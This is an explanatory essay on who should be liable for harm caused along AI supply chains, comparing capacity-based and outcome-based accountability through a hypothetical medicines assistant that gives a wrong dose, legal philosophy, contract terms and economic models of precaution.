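# Who should answer for harm along the AI supply chain: the party able to prevent it or the party that takes responsibility for it

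## The chain of firms and the two grounds for holding one of them to account

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build an AI system and put it to use. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that makes the other's AI work possible; the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 developers of large models, they gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping rarely mentioned names. The map misses private deals, which leave no trace in these documents, but it still shows why, as they put it, responsibility and liability become fragmented when many organisations produce a system together.

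If a system built this way injures somebody, the plausible candidates to answer for it are the firm that was able to prevent the harm and the firm that had taken responsibility for the result or been assigned it by law. With a kettle these are usually the same company, but with an AI product they often differ, because the part that caused the harm may have come from a supplier rather than the company whose name is on the product.

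### Four roles and a wrong dose

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a general-purpose model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build on. A fine-tuner trains that model further on a smaller, more specialised body of data to change how it behaves. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and the computing power for the extra training, while the downstream firm supplies its data and knowledge of the field. Customers then use the result as an online service. A fine-tuner may therefore be selling a model that it has changed but does not fully control.

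An integrator builds the model into an application. It writes the model's standing instructions, connects the model to databases and other software, and designs what the user sees. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority. It decides which of its staff rely on the system, for what, and with how much checking. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and runs a chatbot on them. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" and its Product Liability Directive uses "manufacturer", but neither term matches any one of the four roles exactly.

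In a hypothetical case with all four, Company A trains a general-purpose model. B, a small firm, fine-tunes it on medical material. C builds B's version into a medicines assistant, a program that answers clinicians' questions about drugs and doses. Hospital D gives the assistant to its staff. The assistant states a wrong dose, a staff member follows it, and a patient suffers a loss of €1,000,000.

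The mistake could have started almost anywhere. A's model might be poor at converting units. B's data might contain a misprint, or B's training might have weakened the caution that A had built into the model. C might have left out a check against a table of maximum doses, and D might have told its staff that they no longer needed to look doses up. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. They also describe how knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations but don't know how customers will use the models. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm happens. Professional users understand their own work best but may never hear of a weakness that a firm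 upstream has already found, sometimes because that firm treats the information as a trade secret.

### The two tests

Capacity-based accountability places duties on a party because that party has the control, knowledge and means to prevent or reduce the harm. For the wrong dose, this means asking what each of A, B, C and D could have seen, could have changed and had the means to do. Under outcome-based accountability, a party answers for the result because it took on that responsibility or the law assigned it, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. This means asking who promised the hospital a reliable product and who owed the patient safe treatment.

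These are labels for two tests that appear in the literature under various names. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would assign liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. Recording a downstream firm as the system's owner would not, by itself, make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. This is a capacity test, though the paper does not call it one. Economists use a closely related concept, the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning the party able to reduce the expected harm at least cost. Under "outcome-based regulation", a regulator sets a target, such as a maximum error rate, and lets firms choose how to meet it. That is a different idea, despite the similar wording.

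### Hart, Miller and Honoré

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety (role-responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms (causal responsibility, which a storm can also bear). The doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity-responsibility). The courts found him responsible for the deaths and the lost property (liability-responsibility).

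Hart's capacity-responsibility is easily confused with capacity-based accountability. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, explains Hart's idea as the ability to grasp the considerations relevant to one's actions and to direct one's own behaviour. A hospital with competent managers fully has that ability but cannot change anything inside A's model. Role-responsibility is closer to the outcome test. Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that, for public institutions at least, role-responsibility rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity.

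A better source for the capacity test is the political philosopher David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), which asks who should put a bad situation right. It considers the principle that this task should go to each agent according to its ability to perform it. The usual example is a child drowning off a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the strongest obligation to go in. Miller objected that the principle mixes effectiveness with cost, since the strongest swimmer may also be terrified of the water. Ballivian (2019) quotes and disputes this objection in *The Capacity to Aid*, replying that cost has nothing to do with capacity unless it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. If two people are equally sure to save the child, they are equally obliged to do so, even if one of them will ruin his clothes.

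That may be right about beaches, but it seems wrong about supply chains. Given enough money, A could perhaps test its model on every drug in every hospital's software, while C could add a table of maximum doses in an afternoon. If cost doesn't count, nearly every duty falls on the richest firm, because it could do almost anything if it had to. The cases also differ because the swimmer is able to rescue, and the analogue after an injury is being able to pay. A firm may be able to compensate the patient but have had no means of preventing the error, or the reverse, which is probably B's position.

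The outcome test takes its name from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's term "outcome responsibility", which means responsibility for the good and harm we bring about by what we do. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger is not to blame, but owes an apology and help getting up. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) names three sources of responsibility: our own conduct, the things we choose to take on, and what society imposes on us, informally or by law. He defends all three with the principle of taking the rough with the smooth, under which whoever controls a situation that may turn out well or badly for them must bear the losses because they keep the gains. Outcome-based accountability, as defined above, is broader than Honoré's term because it draws on all three sources.

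Control appears in that principle too, so the two tests are not opposites. The legal theorist Stephen Perry defends a version of outcome responsibility that brings them closer still. According to Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, Perry holds a person responsible for a harmful outcome only if they had the capacity and opportunity to foresee it and so avoid it. This condition removes much of the disagreement between the tests, because without it a party can be answerable for something it had no way of stopping. A thesis by Dzah reports that Miller later included both capacity and outcome responsibility among six factors to weigh in deciding who must remedy a situation.

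### Taking responsibility and being given it

A firm can take on responsibility for a result in several ways. C does so when it sells the assistant under its own name, and also if it promises in its contract with D that the doses will match an approved reference. A hospital takes on responsibility when it accepts the conditions of a licence to treat patients. A statute or a court can also place responsibility on a party that never agreed to it.

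English law makes roughly this distinction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry figures, published a legal statement on harm from AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the statement's two sources of liability: responsibilities that parties assume voluntarily, mainly by contract, and liability that the law imposes, mainly through tort, the law of civil wrongs. One of the statement's examples closely resembles hospital D. An NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because it owes the patient a duty that it cannot delegate. The trust must compensate the patient and can then try to recover some of the money from the developer.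 Duties of this kind are rare in English law, so the example does not apply to every business that buys an AI tool.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin also report that a model developer that only licensed its model might count as the publisher of a defamatory statement the model produced, if the developer had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

In practice, there is no sharp line between taking responsibility and being given it. C chooses to put its name on the assistant but doesn't choose what responsibilities a legislature then attaches to that name, much as, in Honoré's comparison, people choose their friends but not what friendship requires.

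### Before the harm and after it

Some duties apply before anyone is harmed, such as testing a model, warning customers about its weaknesses, keeping records and training staff. A regulator can penalise a firm that neglects them even if every patient stays well. Liability comes afterwards and requires an injury. Ewing notes that tort law generally works on the rule of "no harm, no foul", while rules meant to deter risky behaviour seldom require damage. The capacity test fits duties before harm best, since ordering B to fix something it cannot reach is pointless. Once a patient has lost €1,000,000, the case is much stronger for naming one party who must answer, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. A legislator can use a different test at each stage, so that A has to test its model and D has to pay the patient.

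Five legal terms describe who must pay for harm and when. Negligence is liability for carelessness. It applies when a party owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, though a person harmed by a product must normally still show that it was defective. Joint and several liability allows the victim to claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. Recourse is the right of the party that has paid to recover money from the others who are liable. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or liabilities.

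Suppose the patient sues only D, under joint and several liability, and collects the full €1,000,000. D then recovers, say, €800,000 from C. B has agreed to indemnify C for mistakes in B's training data but has only €100,000, so C bears €700,000 and D bears the €200,000 it could not pass on. The contracts and B's insolvency affect how the firms divide the loss, but not how much the patient receives.

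Arriving at a figure like €800,000 is the hard part. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical chain, in which one company supplies training data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The paper finds that each company's share of the harm is difficult to prove under existing rules. It suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted land and putting the burden of proof on the contributors.

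### What is wrong with each test on its own

Holding a party to account only because it could have prevented a harm can burden one that did nothing wrong, such as the strongest swimmer on a beach where someone else pushed a child into the water. Perhaps A could have blocked every answer that recommends more than the published maximum dose, but A sold a general model and may never have heard of the medicines assistant.

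The capacity test also gives firms a reason to know and control less, because their duties shrink with their knowledge and control. A firm can skip tests that would reveal a problem, keep no logs, or release its model for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the model. The obvious repair is to count the knowledge and control that a firm ought to have had. Negligence law does something similar when it measures people against what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But capacity is then no longer the only test, because someone must first decide how hard a firm must look and how much control it must keep, and what the firm was able to do cannot settle that.

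Holding a party responsible solely because of the outcome can burden one that could have changed nothing. Adams's *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes* (2014), a limited defence of such responsibility, begins by asking whether we should answer only for doing the best we can. The same problem can arise in the AI supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, which can leave responsibility with people who have no practical control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2023 that some companies dealing directly with customers, perhaps small ones, would lack the power or access to address every risk in what they sell.

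Honoré's principle offers a partial answer. C profits when the assistant works well, so it can fairly bear the loss when the assistant causes harm. The principle is less convincing for D if the hospital had little choice of supplier and no way to inspect what it bought. A defender of the outcome test can add that D need not bear the final loss, since it has recourse against the firms upstream. But D can recover its loss only if it can show what went wrong inside a model it has never been able to examine, and if no contract in the chain excludes the claim.

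## What each firm in the chain can do, and what it accepts as its job

If hospital D wants to know why the medicines assistant gave a wrong dose, it has to ask C, which may have to ask B, which may have to ask A. Each firm can see, correct and stop different things. The table below assumes that A hosts the model on computers it controls, and that the other firms send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. B fine-tunes the model through the same API.

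| Stage | Who can see a fault | Who can correct it | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and base behaviour | A; the others see only bad answers | A | A, for every customer |
| Fine-tuning | B; A in part | B, within the limits A sets | A or B |
| Instructions and tools | C | C | C; A by cutting off access |
| Monitoring and updates | A sees requests, C sees the application's logs, D sees patients | A for the model, C for the application | A or C |
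| Setting and human oversight | D | D | D, in its own wards |

Only A can retrain a base model that converts units badly. C can work around the weakness by giving the arithmetic to ordinary software, if it knows about the weakness. B is best placed to find a misprint in its own medical data, but it may not notice that its training has made the model less cautious. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened models' safety training. B could therefore introduce a fault without doing anything that looks careless, and would discover it only by repeating safety tests that A ran on the original model.

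C has the most freedom over instructions and tools, and can correct them easily. It can add the table of maximum doses, or make the program refuse to answer when a patient's weight is missing. Monitoring is harder because the evidence lies in three places. A may see the request but never the patient, and D, which sees the patient, may not see the full request. A can also update the model after C has finished testing it, which makes C's test results out of date even though C has changed nothing.

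D alone decides whether a nurse may act on an answer before a second person has checked it. It can also stop using the assistant within minutes, though other hospitals will keep using it. Nearly every firm in the chain can stop something, but usually only one or two can correct a given fault. A capacity test that counts the power to stop would therefore make all four firms answerable for almost any error. Counting only the power to correct would make far fewer firms answerable, but it would excuse a firm that couldn't correct the fault, knew about it, and kept the system running anyway.

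### Hosted models and released weights

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, inspect it and change it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than a firm that fine-tunes through an API. The original developer, however, sees less of those changes and has less control over them.

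Suppose A discovers the fault in unit conversion six months after release. If A hosts the model, it can fix the fault for all its customers or withdraw the model. If A released the weights, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot recall the existing copies, make B install the new version, or make C read the warning. It may not know that either firm exists.

If A hosts the model, a duty based on A's capacity to prevent harm therefore lasts as long as the service does. If A releases the weights, most of that duty has to apply before release, to testing, documentation and the decision to release at all. Afterwards, whoever runs a copy can update it or switch it off. A chose to give up that power, so there is a good case for judging the release decision strictly.

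### How far along the chain a firm can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may know neither the companies nor the data passing between them. Even within the horizon its knowledge is incomplete. For example, it may know who trained a model, but not necessarily what data they used or what tests they ran.

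One vendor sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If such a service recognises some groups of people badly, every application built on it inherits the problem. A university that noticed would have trouble working out where the problem began. The chain can also change from one request to the next, because a program may call different outside services depending on the user's input.

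Cobbe and colleagues say that regulation built around risk management is arguably unsuited to these chains, because assessing a system's risks takes knowledge of how it was made and how people will use it, and in many cases no single firm has enough of both. That seems too pessimistic for the medicines assistant. C doesn't need A's training data to test 500 doses against a published reference, which would catch many errors whatever their origin. A firm's limited view of the chain matters more when an error is rare, or when somebody has to prove which firm caused it.

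Firms can see a little further along the supply chain if they try. A developer can ask customers who they are and what they intend to build, as banks do, and can monitor its service for misuse. Both measures reveal only one or two more steps in the chain. Tracking the flow of data could reveal more, but it requires cooperation between firms that may have no contract with one another.

The 2023 paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how long or complex real chains are. The mapping by Cen and colleagues, published in November 2026, supplies some measurements. They started from 36 developers and ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read each page twice and recorded who supplied, financed or worked with whom. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 records by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with a wrong status,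 and could not check the other four against their sources.

On this map, OpenAI has 311 direct links to suppliers and customers, and 852 organisations are within two steps downstream. ByteDance, for instance, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. So a developer that knows only its direct customers misses much of its model's reach.

The map also shows that much of the chain runs through a few companies. Among 3,677 companies with established ties, the most connected tenth hold about 80% of the relationships. The share is about 86% for computing power and hardware, 85% for models and 71% for data. Concentration has been rising even as more companies join the network. These figures count publicly documented relationships, not sales, and the search started from big developers, so it was bound to find a lot about them. Cen and colleagues think figures based on revenue would probably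 show even more concentration.

An integrator, then, can see only a short way along the supply chain, but the paths beyond that point often lead back to the same few companies. A regulator that wants faults in base models corrected therefore has few firms to approach. This helps the injured patient less, because the map links organisations and cannot show which version of which model produced the wrong dose.

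### What engineers regard as somebody else's work

A firm may be able to prevent a harm even if no one there thinks it is their job. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. They studied how building systems from ready-made modules affects the use of responsible-AI guidelines, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm.

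The engineers often saw the guidelines' questions as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. Some of the work went to low-status staff. They believed other work belonged to the next or previous person in the chain. In the medicines example, B's engineer would assume that A had tested unit conversion and that C would test the doses, while C's engineer would assume that B had done both. Both engineers' assumptions are reasonable, but the doses would go untested.

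Widder and Nafus trace the pattern to several industry habits, including modular design, the pursuit of scale and a focus on the customer. Checklists don't fit these habits well, because they assume an engineer who can see and control the whole system. Widder and Nafus instead favour "located accountability", the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea that an engineer should start from her actual position and consider what she owes to the people her work connects her with, inside and outside the chain.

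Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how many reason that way or what their employers' policies are. An engineer's belief that she can't address a harm is also weak evidence that her firm can't, because she may lack only time, access or a manager's permission, which the firm could give her. Judging a firm's capacity by such beliefs would excuse it because of how it had organised its own staff.

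### What developers' contracts take on and pass down

Firms limit their responsibility more deliberately in contracts. According to Cobbe and colleagues, companies that host AI services typically offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, at least to smaller customers. These terms let the company change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for how it is used and what results. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum likewise noticed that software vendors claimed strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for what the programs did. Hosting has since given vendors far more control after the sale, but they still disclaim responsibility.

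In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers were mostly alike. Neither company promised correct answers. OpenAI warranted that its service would match its documentation, but apart from limited promises like this, both companies supplied their services "as is". Both capped most of their liability to a customer at the fees that customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Their usage policies restricted what customers could build and called for a qualified professional to be involved when a product gave medical advice to the public.

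Both companies did accept one substantial risk by promising to defend customers against claims that authorised use of the service infringed someone's intellectual property, including claims about the training data. The promise had exceptions, such as changes the customer had made and combinations with other companies' products. In turn, Anthropic's customers had to indemnify it against claims arising from their inputs or from use that broke its rules. OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against claims about their own applications, among others.

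Suppose A uses terms like these and C paid it €40,000 last year. In the earlier example, D recovered €800,000 from C. Even if A's poor unit conversion caused the wrong dose, C could recover at most €40,000 of that from A under the contract. The intellectual-property indemnity would not cover the loss, because a wrong dose does not infringe copyright. If the patient sued A directly, and A's terms resembled OpenAI's, A could ask C to cover that claim as well.

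This split has some logic besides bargaining power. Customers cannot inspect the training data, so it makes sense for A to bear the copyright risk. Accuracy depends partly on uses that A never sees, which supports sharing the cost of a wrong dose. But it hardly justifies a cap based on last year's fees, which are unrelated to A's part in the error.

A developer that releases a model's weights has even less control over how the model is used. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3 models disclaimed warranties and required users to cover Meta against other people's claims arising from their use of the models. Williams and colleagues interpret developers' disclaimers about downstream changes as a sign that developers worry about those changes.

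For these reasons, people sometimes call integrators a squeezed middle. C buys on standard terms from a supplier that hardly needs its business, and sells to hospitals that may insist on firm promises about accuracy, so it ends up promising more than anyone has promised it. It can't inspect the model's inner workings, and its name is on the product when something goes wrong. But C chose the model, writes the instructions, and can charge for the risk or insure against it. A large integrator can also negotiate better terms. The contracts don't settle everything, because the patient never signed them and some laws override such clauses.

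### Where experts place responsibility

AI risk specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) assigned developers much more responsibility than those contracts do. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

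The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They scored how responsible seven kinds of actor were for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it.

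Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility score of 4 to 5 across nearly all 24 risks, and the experts reached consensus on most of these. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on most risks. People affected by AI without necessarily using it scored 2 to 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. The paper describes deployers as bearing moderate to high responsibility across many risks. It is inconsistent about users, whose responsibility is "at most 'moderate'" in the results but moderate to high in the discussion. Integrators have no separate category. C would be both a specialised developer and a deployer under the definitions in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web page about the study.

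The experts argued that preventing harm centrally works better than reacting to it in many separate places. One compared developers to social media platforms, calling the platforms "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues add that a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once, and that for the gravest risks, action by deployers or users would come too late or on too small a scale.

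The scores show what this group of specialists believes, but they give no basis for choosing between the capacity test and the outcome test. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). One expert might give A a 4 because it can fix a problem that others ought to deal with, while another might give the same score because A ought to fix a problem that it can't solve alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should. They also describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

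The panel's members volunteered for a survey on AI risk, so they may worry about it more than their colleagues do. More than two-thirds of those who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine people came from frontier AI companies. The risks in the survey also differ greatly from ordinary product failures. A high score for preventing AI-assisted weapons is little help in deciding who should compensate a patient for a wrong dose. The study is better evidence for giving developers duties before harm occurs than for making them pay afterwards.

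### Firms that modify someone else's model

Duties on the original developer can fail if another firm undoes its work. Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and the UK, define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model by fine-tuning it or building software around it that changes what it can do. The term covers B and often C.

Firms that modify an existing model can add risk by weakening its safeguards or making it more capable, and they may do either unintentionally. Research cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. Most of the improvements it studied, including fine-tuning and adding tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. These firms are also numerous. A Microsoft service that let customers modify OpenAI's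 models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Yet when Williams and colleagues' paper appeared in 2025, there were surprisingly few verified cases of a downstream change causing real harm, perhaps because the cause is hard to prove.

The paper considers three policies. Legislators could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangers and report incidents. These rules would apply to the firm that made the change, but it may know too little about the underlying model to comply, and the burden would fall hardest on small companies. Legislators could instead require the original developers to guard against later modifications, if necessary by limiting what customers may change. Regulators would then have far fewer firms to supervise, but no developer can foresee every modification, a cautious one might forbid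 useful changes, and regulators could not intervene downstream if the safeguards failed. The lightest policy is to pass no new rules and either clarify how existing tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance, but this may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups. Where the law regulates original developers, they would also give those developers some duty to reduce the risks of modification. They would directly regulate only downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This threshold is based on capacity, and it is most likely to cover firms that modify powerful models with released weights, because the original developer has little control left over those models. B, which fine-tunes a hosted model on drug data, would probably fall below the threshold, and the law would deal with its mistakes mainly by making it liable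 to the people they injure.

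## How liability rules change the precautions firms take

If A knows it will never pay for a wrong dose, it has less reason to test how its model converts units. Economists therefore judge a liability rule mainly by what it leads firms to do before anyone is hurt. Contracts and insolvency also affect the precautions firms take, because firms can foresee them and plan around them.

### Avoiding a loss and bearing it

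The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this approach its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Apart from serving justice, he thought, accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing because the precautions would cost more than the harm. The loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

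Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the comparison. A judge using their version decides only who could best have found out whether a table of maximum doses is worth its price, not whether it is. This test is narrower than one based only on the ability to prevent harm, which would reach every firm able to switch the assistant off.

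The party best able to bear a loss may not be the one best able to prevent it. B, for example, could correct a misprint in its data for almost nothing but could never pay for the injury. An insurer with thousands of policyholders could easily absorb a loss of €1,000,000 that would ruin most patients. Calabresi counted loss spreading separately from accident prevention because it reduces hardship without preventing any accidents.

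Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, would allocate liability for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. The evidence would include the party's access to information such as safety test results, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means.

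Kolt prefers these criteria to one based on blame, because firms could deny fault by pointing to an AI agent's autonomy. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an operator can escape liability by exercising less control, as it can under the capacity test. Kolt's criterion of resources is harder to evade, since exercising less control does not make a firm poorer. B remains a difficult case because it meets one of the two criteria and fails the other.

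In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase gave a reason to think that the choice of liable party might not affect safety. If the law holds a firm liable for a loss that someone else could avoid more cheaply, the firm can pay them to avoid it. If bargaining is free and everyone knows the costs, the firms will end up with the same precautions whichever of them is liable. The legal rule then determines only who pays for those precautions.

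### One developer and one hospital

To see when this works, we can leave out B and C and suppose that A sells its model directly to D. Each year there is a 1% chance of a wrong dose that costs a patient €1,000,000, so the expected harm is €10,000 a year. A can halve the chance by spending €1,000 a year on tests. D can also halve it, by spending €3,000 on a second person to check doses. If both act, the chance falls to 0.25%. The last column of the table shows what happens if D's checks cost less.

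| Who takes care | Expected harm | Total cost if D's checks cost €3,000 | Total cost if D's checks cost €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| A only | €5,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| D only | €5,000 | €8,000 | €7,000 |
| Both | €2,500 | €6,500 | €5,500 |

When D's checks cost €3,000, the cheapest arrangement is for A alone to take care, because once A has run its tests, they would prevent only €2,500 of harm.

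If the law makes A pay for every wrong dose, A runs the tests, because they cost €6,000 and save it €10,000 in damages. D does nothing, which is right in this case.

If D must pay instead and the two firms cannot bargain, A has no reason to test. D spends €3,000 to avoid €5,000 of expected harm, and the total is €8,000. If they can bargain, D can pay A to run the tests. A will accept any price above €1,000, and D will offer up to €3,000, which is what its own checks cost for the same reduction. They might settle on €2,000. D then drops its checks and the total falls to €6,000, as expected from Coase's argument.

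Real firms may not reach this bargain. D has to know that the tests exist and roughly what they cost, and be able to confirm that A ran them. It also needs a supplier willing to negotiate, which is unlikely for a small customer given the standard contracts described earlier. When nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi advised putting the loss on the "best briber", the party that can most easily pay others to take care. In the full chain that might be C, which deals with firms on both sides.

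Bargaining also fails if the liable party cannot pay for the harm. If D were a clinic with only €100,000 to lose, its expected loss would be 1% of that, or €1,000 a year, however large the patient's claim. Halving the risk would save it only €500, so it wouldn't spend €3,000 on its own checks or pay A €1,000 for tests. Nobody would take precautions, the total would stay at €10,000, and patients would bear €9,000 of it. The clinic would need at least €200,000 at stake for A's tests to be worth buying, and at least €600,000 for its own checks to be worthwhile.

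The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Free bargaining can't solve it, because the clinic has nothing to gain from the bargain. Making A liable would solve it here, if A can pay. Compulsory insurance also guarantees that the patient is compensated, but its effect on safety depends on the premium. An insurer that can verify A's tests might charge about €5,000 with them and €10,000 without, giving the clinic a good reason to buy the tests. An insurer that can't verify them will charge the same premium either way, so the clinic will again have no reason to pay for them.

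### When both firms should act

Suppose D finds a way to check doses for €2,000. Both firms should now take care, for a total of €5,500. If A alone is liable, A runs its tests but D does not check doses, and the total is €6,000. A could profitably pay D to check, since the checks would save A €2,500, but the firms would again have to strike a bargain.

Splitting the loss equally gives the same result, though it looks fairer. A still runs its tests, because half the benefit is more than their €1,000 cost. D's checks would then prevent another €2,500 of harm, but D bears only half of that. It would be spending €2,000 to save €1,250, so it does not run them. The total stays at €6,000.

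No other split works either. D needs to bear at least 80% of the loss before its checks pay for themselves, and A needs to bear at least 40% to go on testing when D checks, which adds up to 120%.

This is a problem for proposals that rely on dividing liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to argue that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves any of them without liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. In its example, the human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. The argument is sound, but the arithmetic shows that even a party with some exposure may invest too little. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would divide liability among everyone whose design decisions shaped an output,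 according to how specific their intentions were and what they could foresee. That may be a fair way to share a loss that has already happened, but the paper's other proposal, that everyone in the chain should owe a duty of care, is more useful for prevention.

A standard of care works because it changes what a careless firm stands to lose. Suppose the courts expect A to test and D to check. If A has tested, D pays the whole loss if it skips its checks and none of it if it checks. The checks cost €2,000 and skipping them brings €5,000 of expected liability, so D checks. If A must pay for any harm that happens despite D's checks, it expects to pay €3,500 with testing (the tests plus the remaining €2,500 of expected harm) and €5,000 without, so it tests. The tests, checks and remaining expected harm total €5,500. Checking frees D from the entire loss under this rule, whereas a split rewards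 D only for its share of the harm that the checks prevent.

The courts could instead excuse both firms if both were careful. Both firms would take the same precautions as before, but patients would bear the remaining €2,500 a year. The choice between these two rules therefore affects only who pays, which is a matter for the outcome test.

Under a standard of care, a court has to know which precautions are worth taking, and it can get this wrong. If it required checks from a hospital that would have to spend €3,000 on them, the total would rise from €6,000 to €6,500. Courts also look mainly at precautions they can see, and rarely ask whether a firm should have offered its product for so many uses. Strict liability does make a firm consider that question.

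Kolt warns that liability could also discourage big developers from building specialist AI agents. Agency law expects more from agents with special skills, so by analogy a medical AI agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same job. Big developers could then leave specialist agents to smaller companies that make less reliable ones.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

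So far, A's and D's precautions have been separate decisions. But a firm that adapts a model starts from whatever the developer hands over, and the developer can take advantage of this. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. The rule in their model is a minimum safety level that applies before any harm occurs, rather than liability afterwards.

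The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise but not lower. Either firm can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. Both want as much profit as possible and can predict what the other will do. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and a firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its costs.

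Suppose the price of safety and both cost factors are 1, and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875. If the developer added nothing, it would save its safety costs, but the specialist would still add only 0.25. Revenue would halve and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125, so the developer also invests in safety.

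Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to bring the product's safety to 0.49, a level it already exceeds. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer gets half the revenue at no cost, so its profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

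In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, and safety also ends at 0.49. Safety can fall much further. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring the rule. A minimum of 0.50 or above can't reduce safety, because the product has to be at least as safe as it was before.

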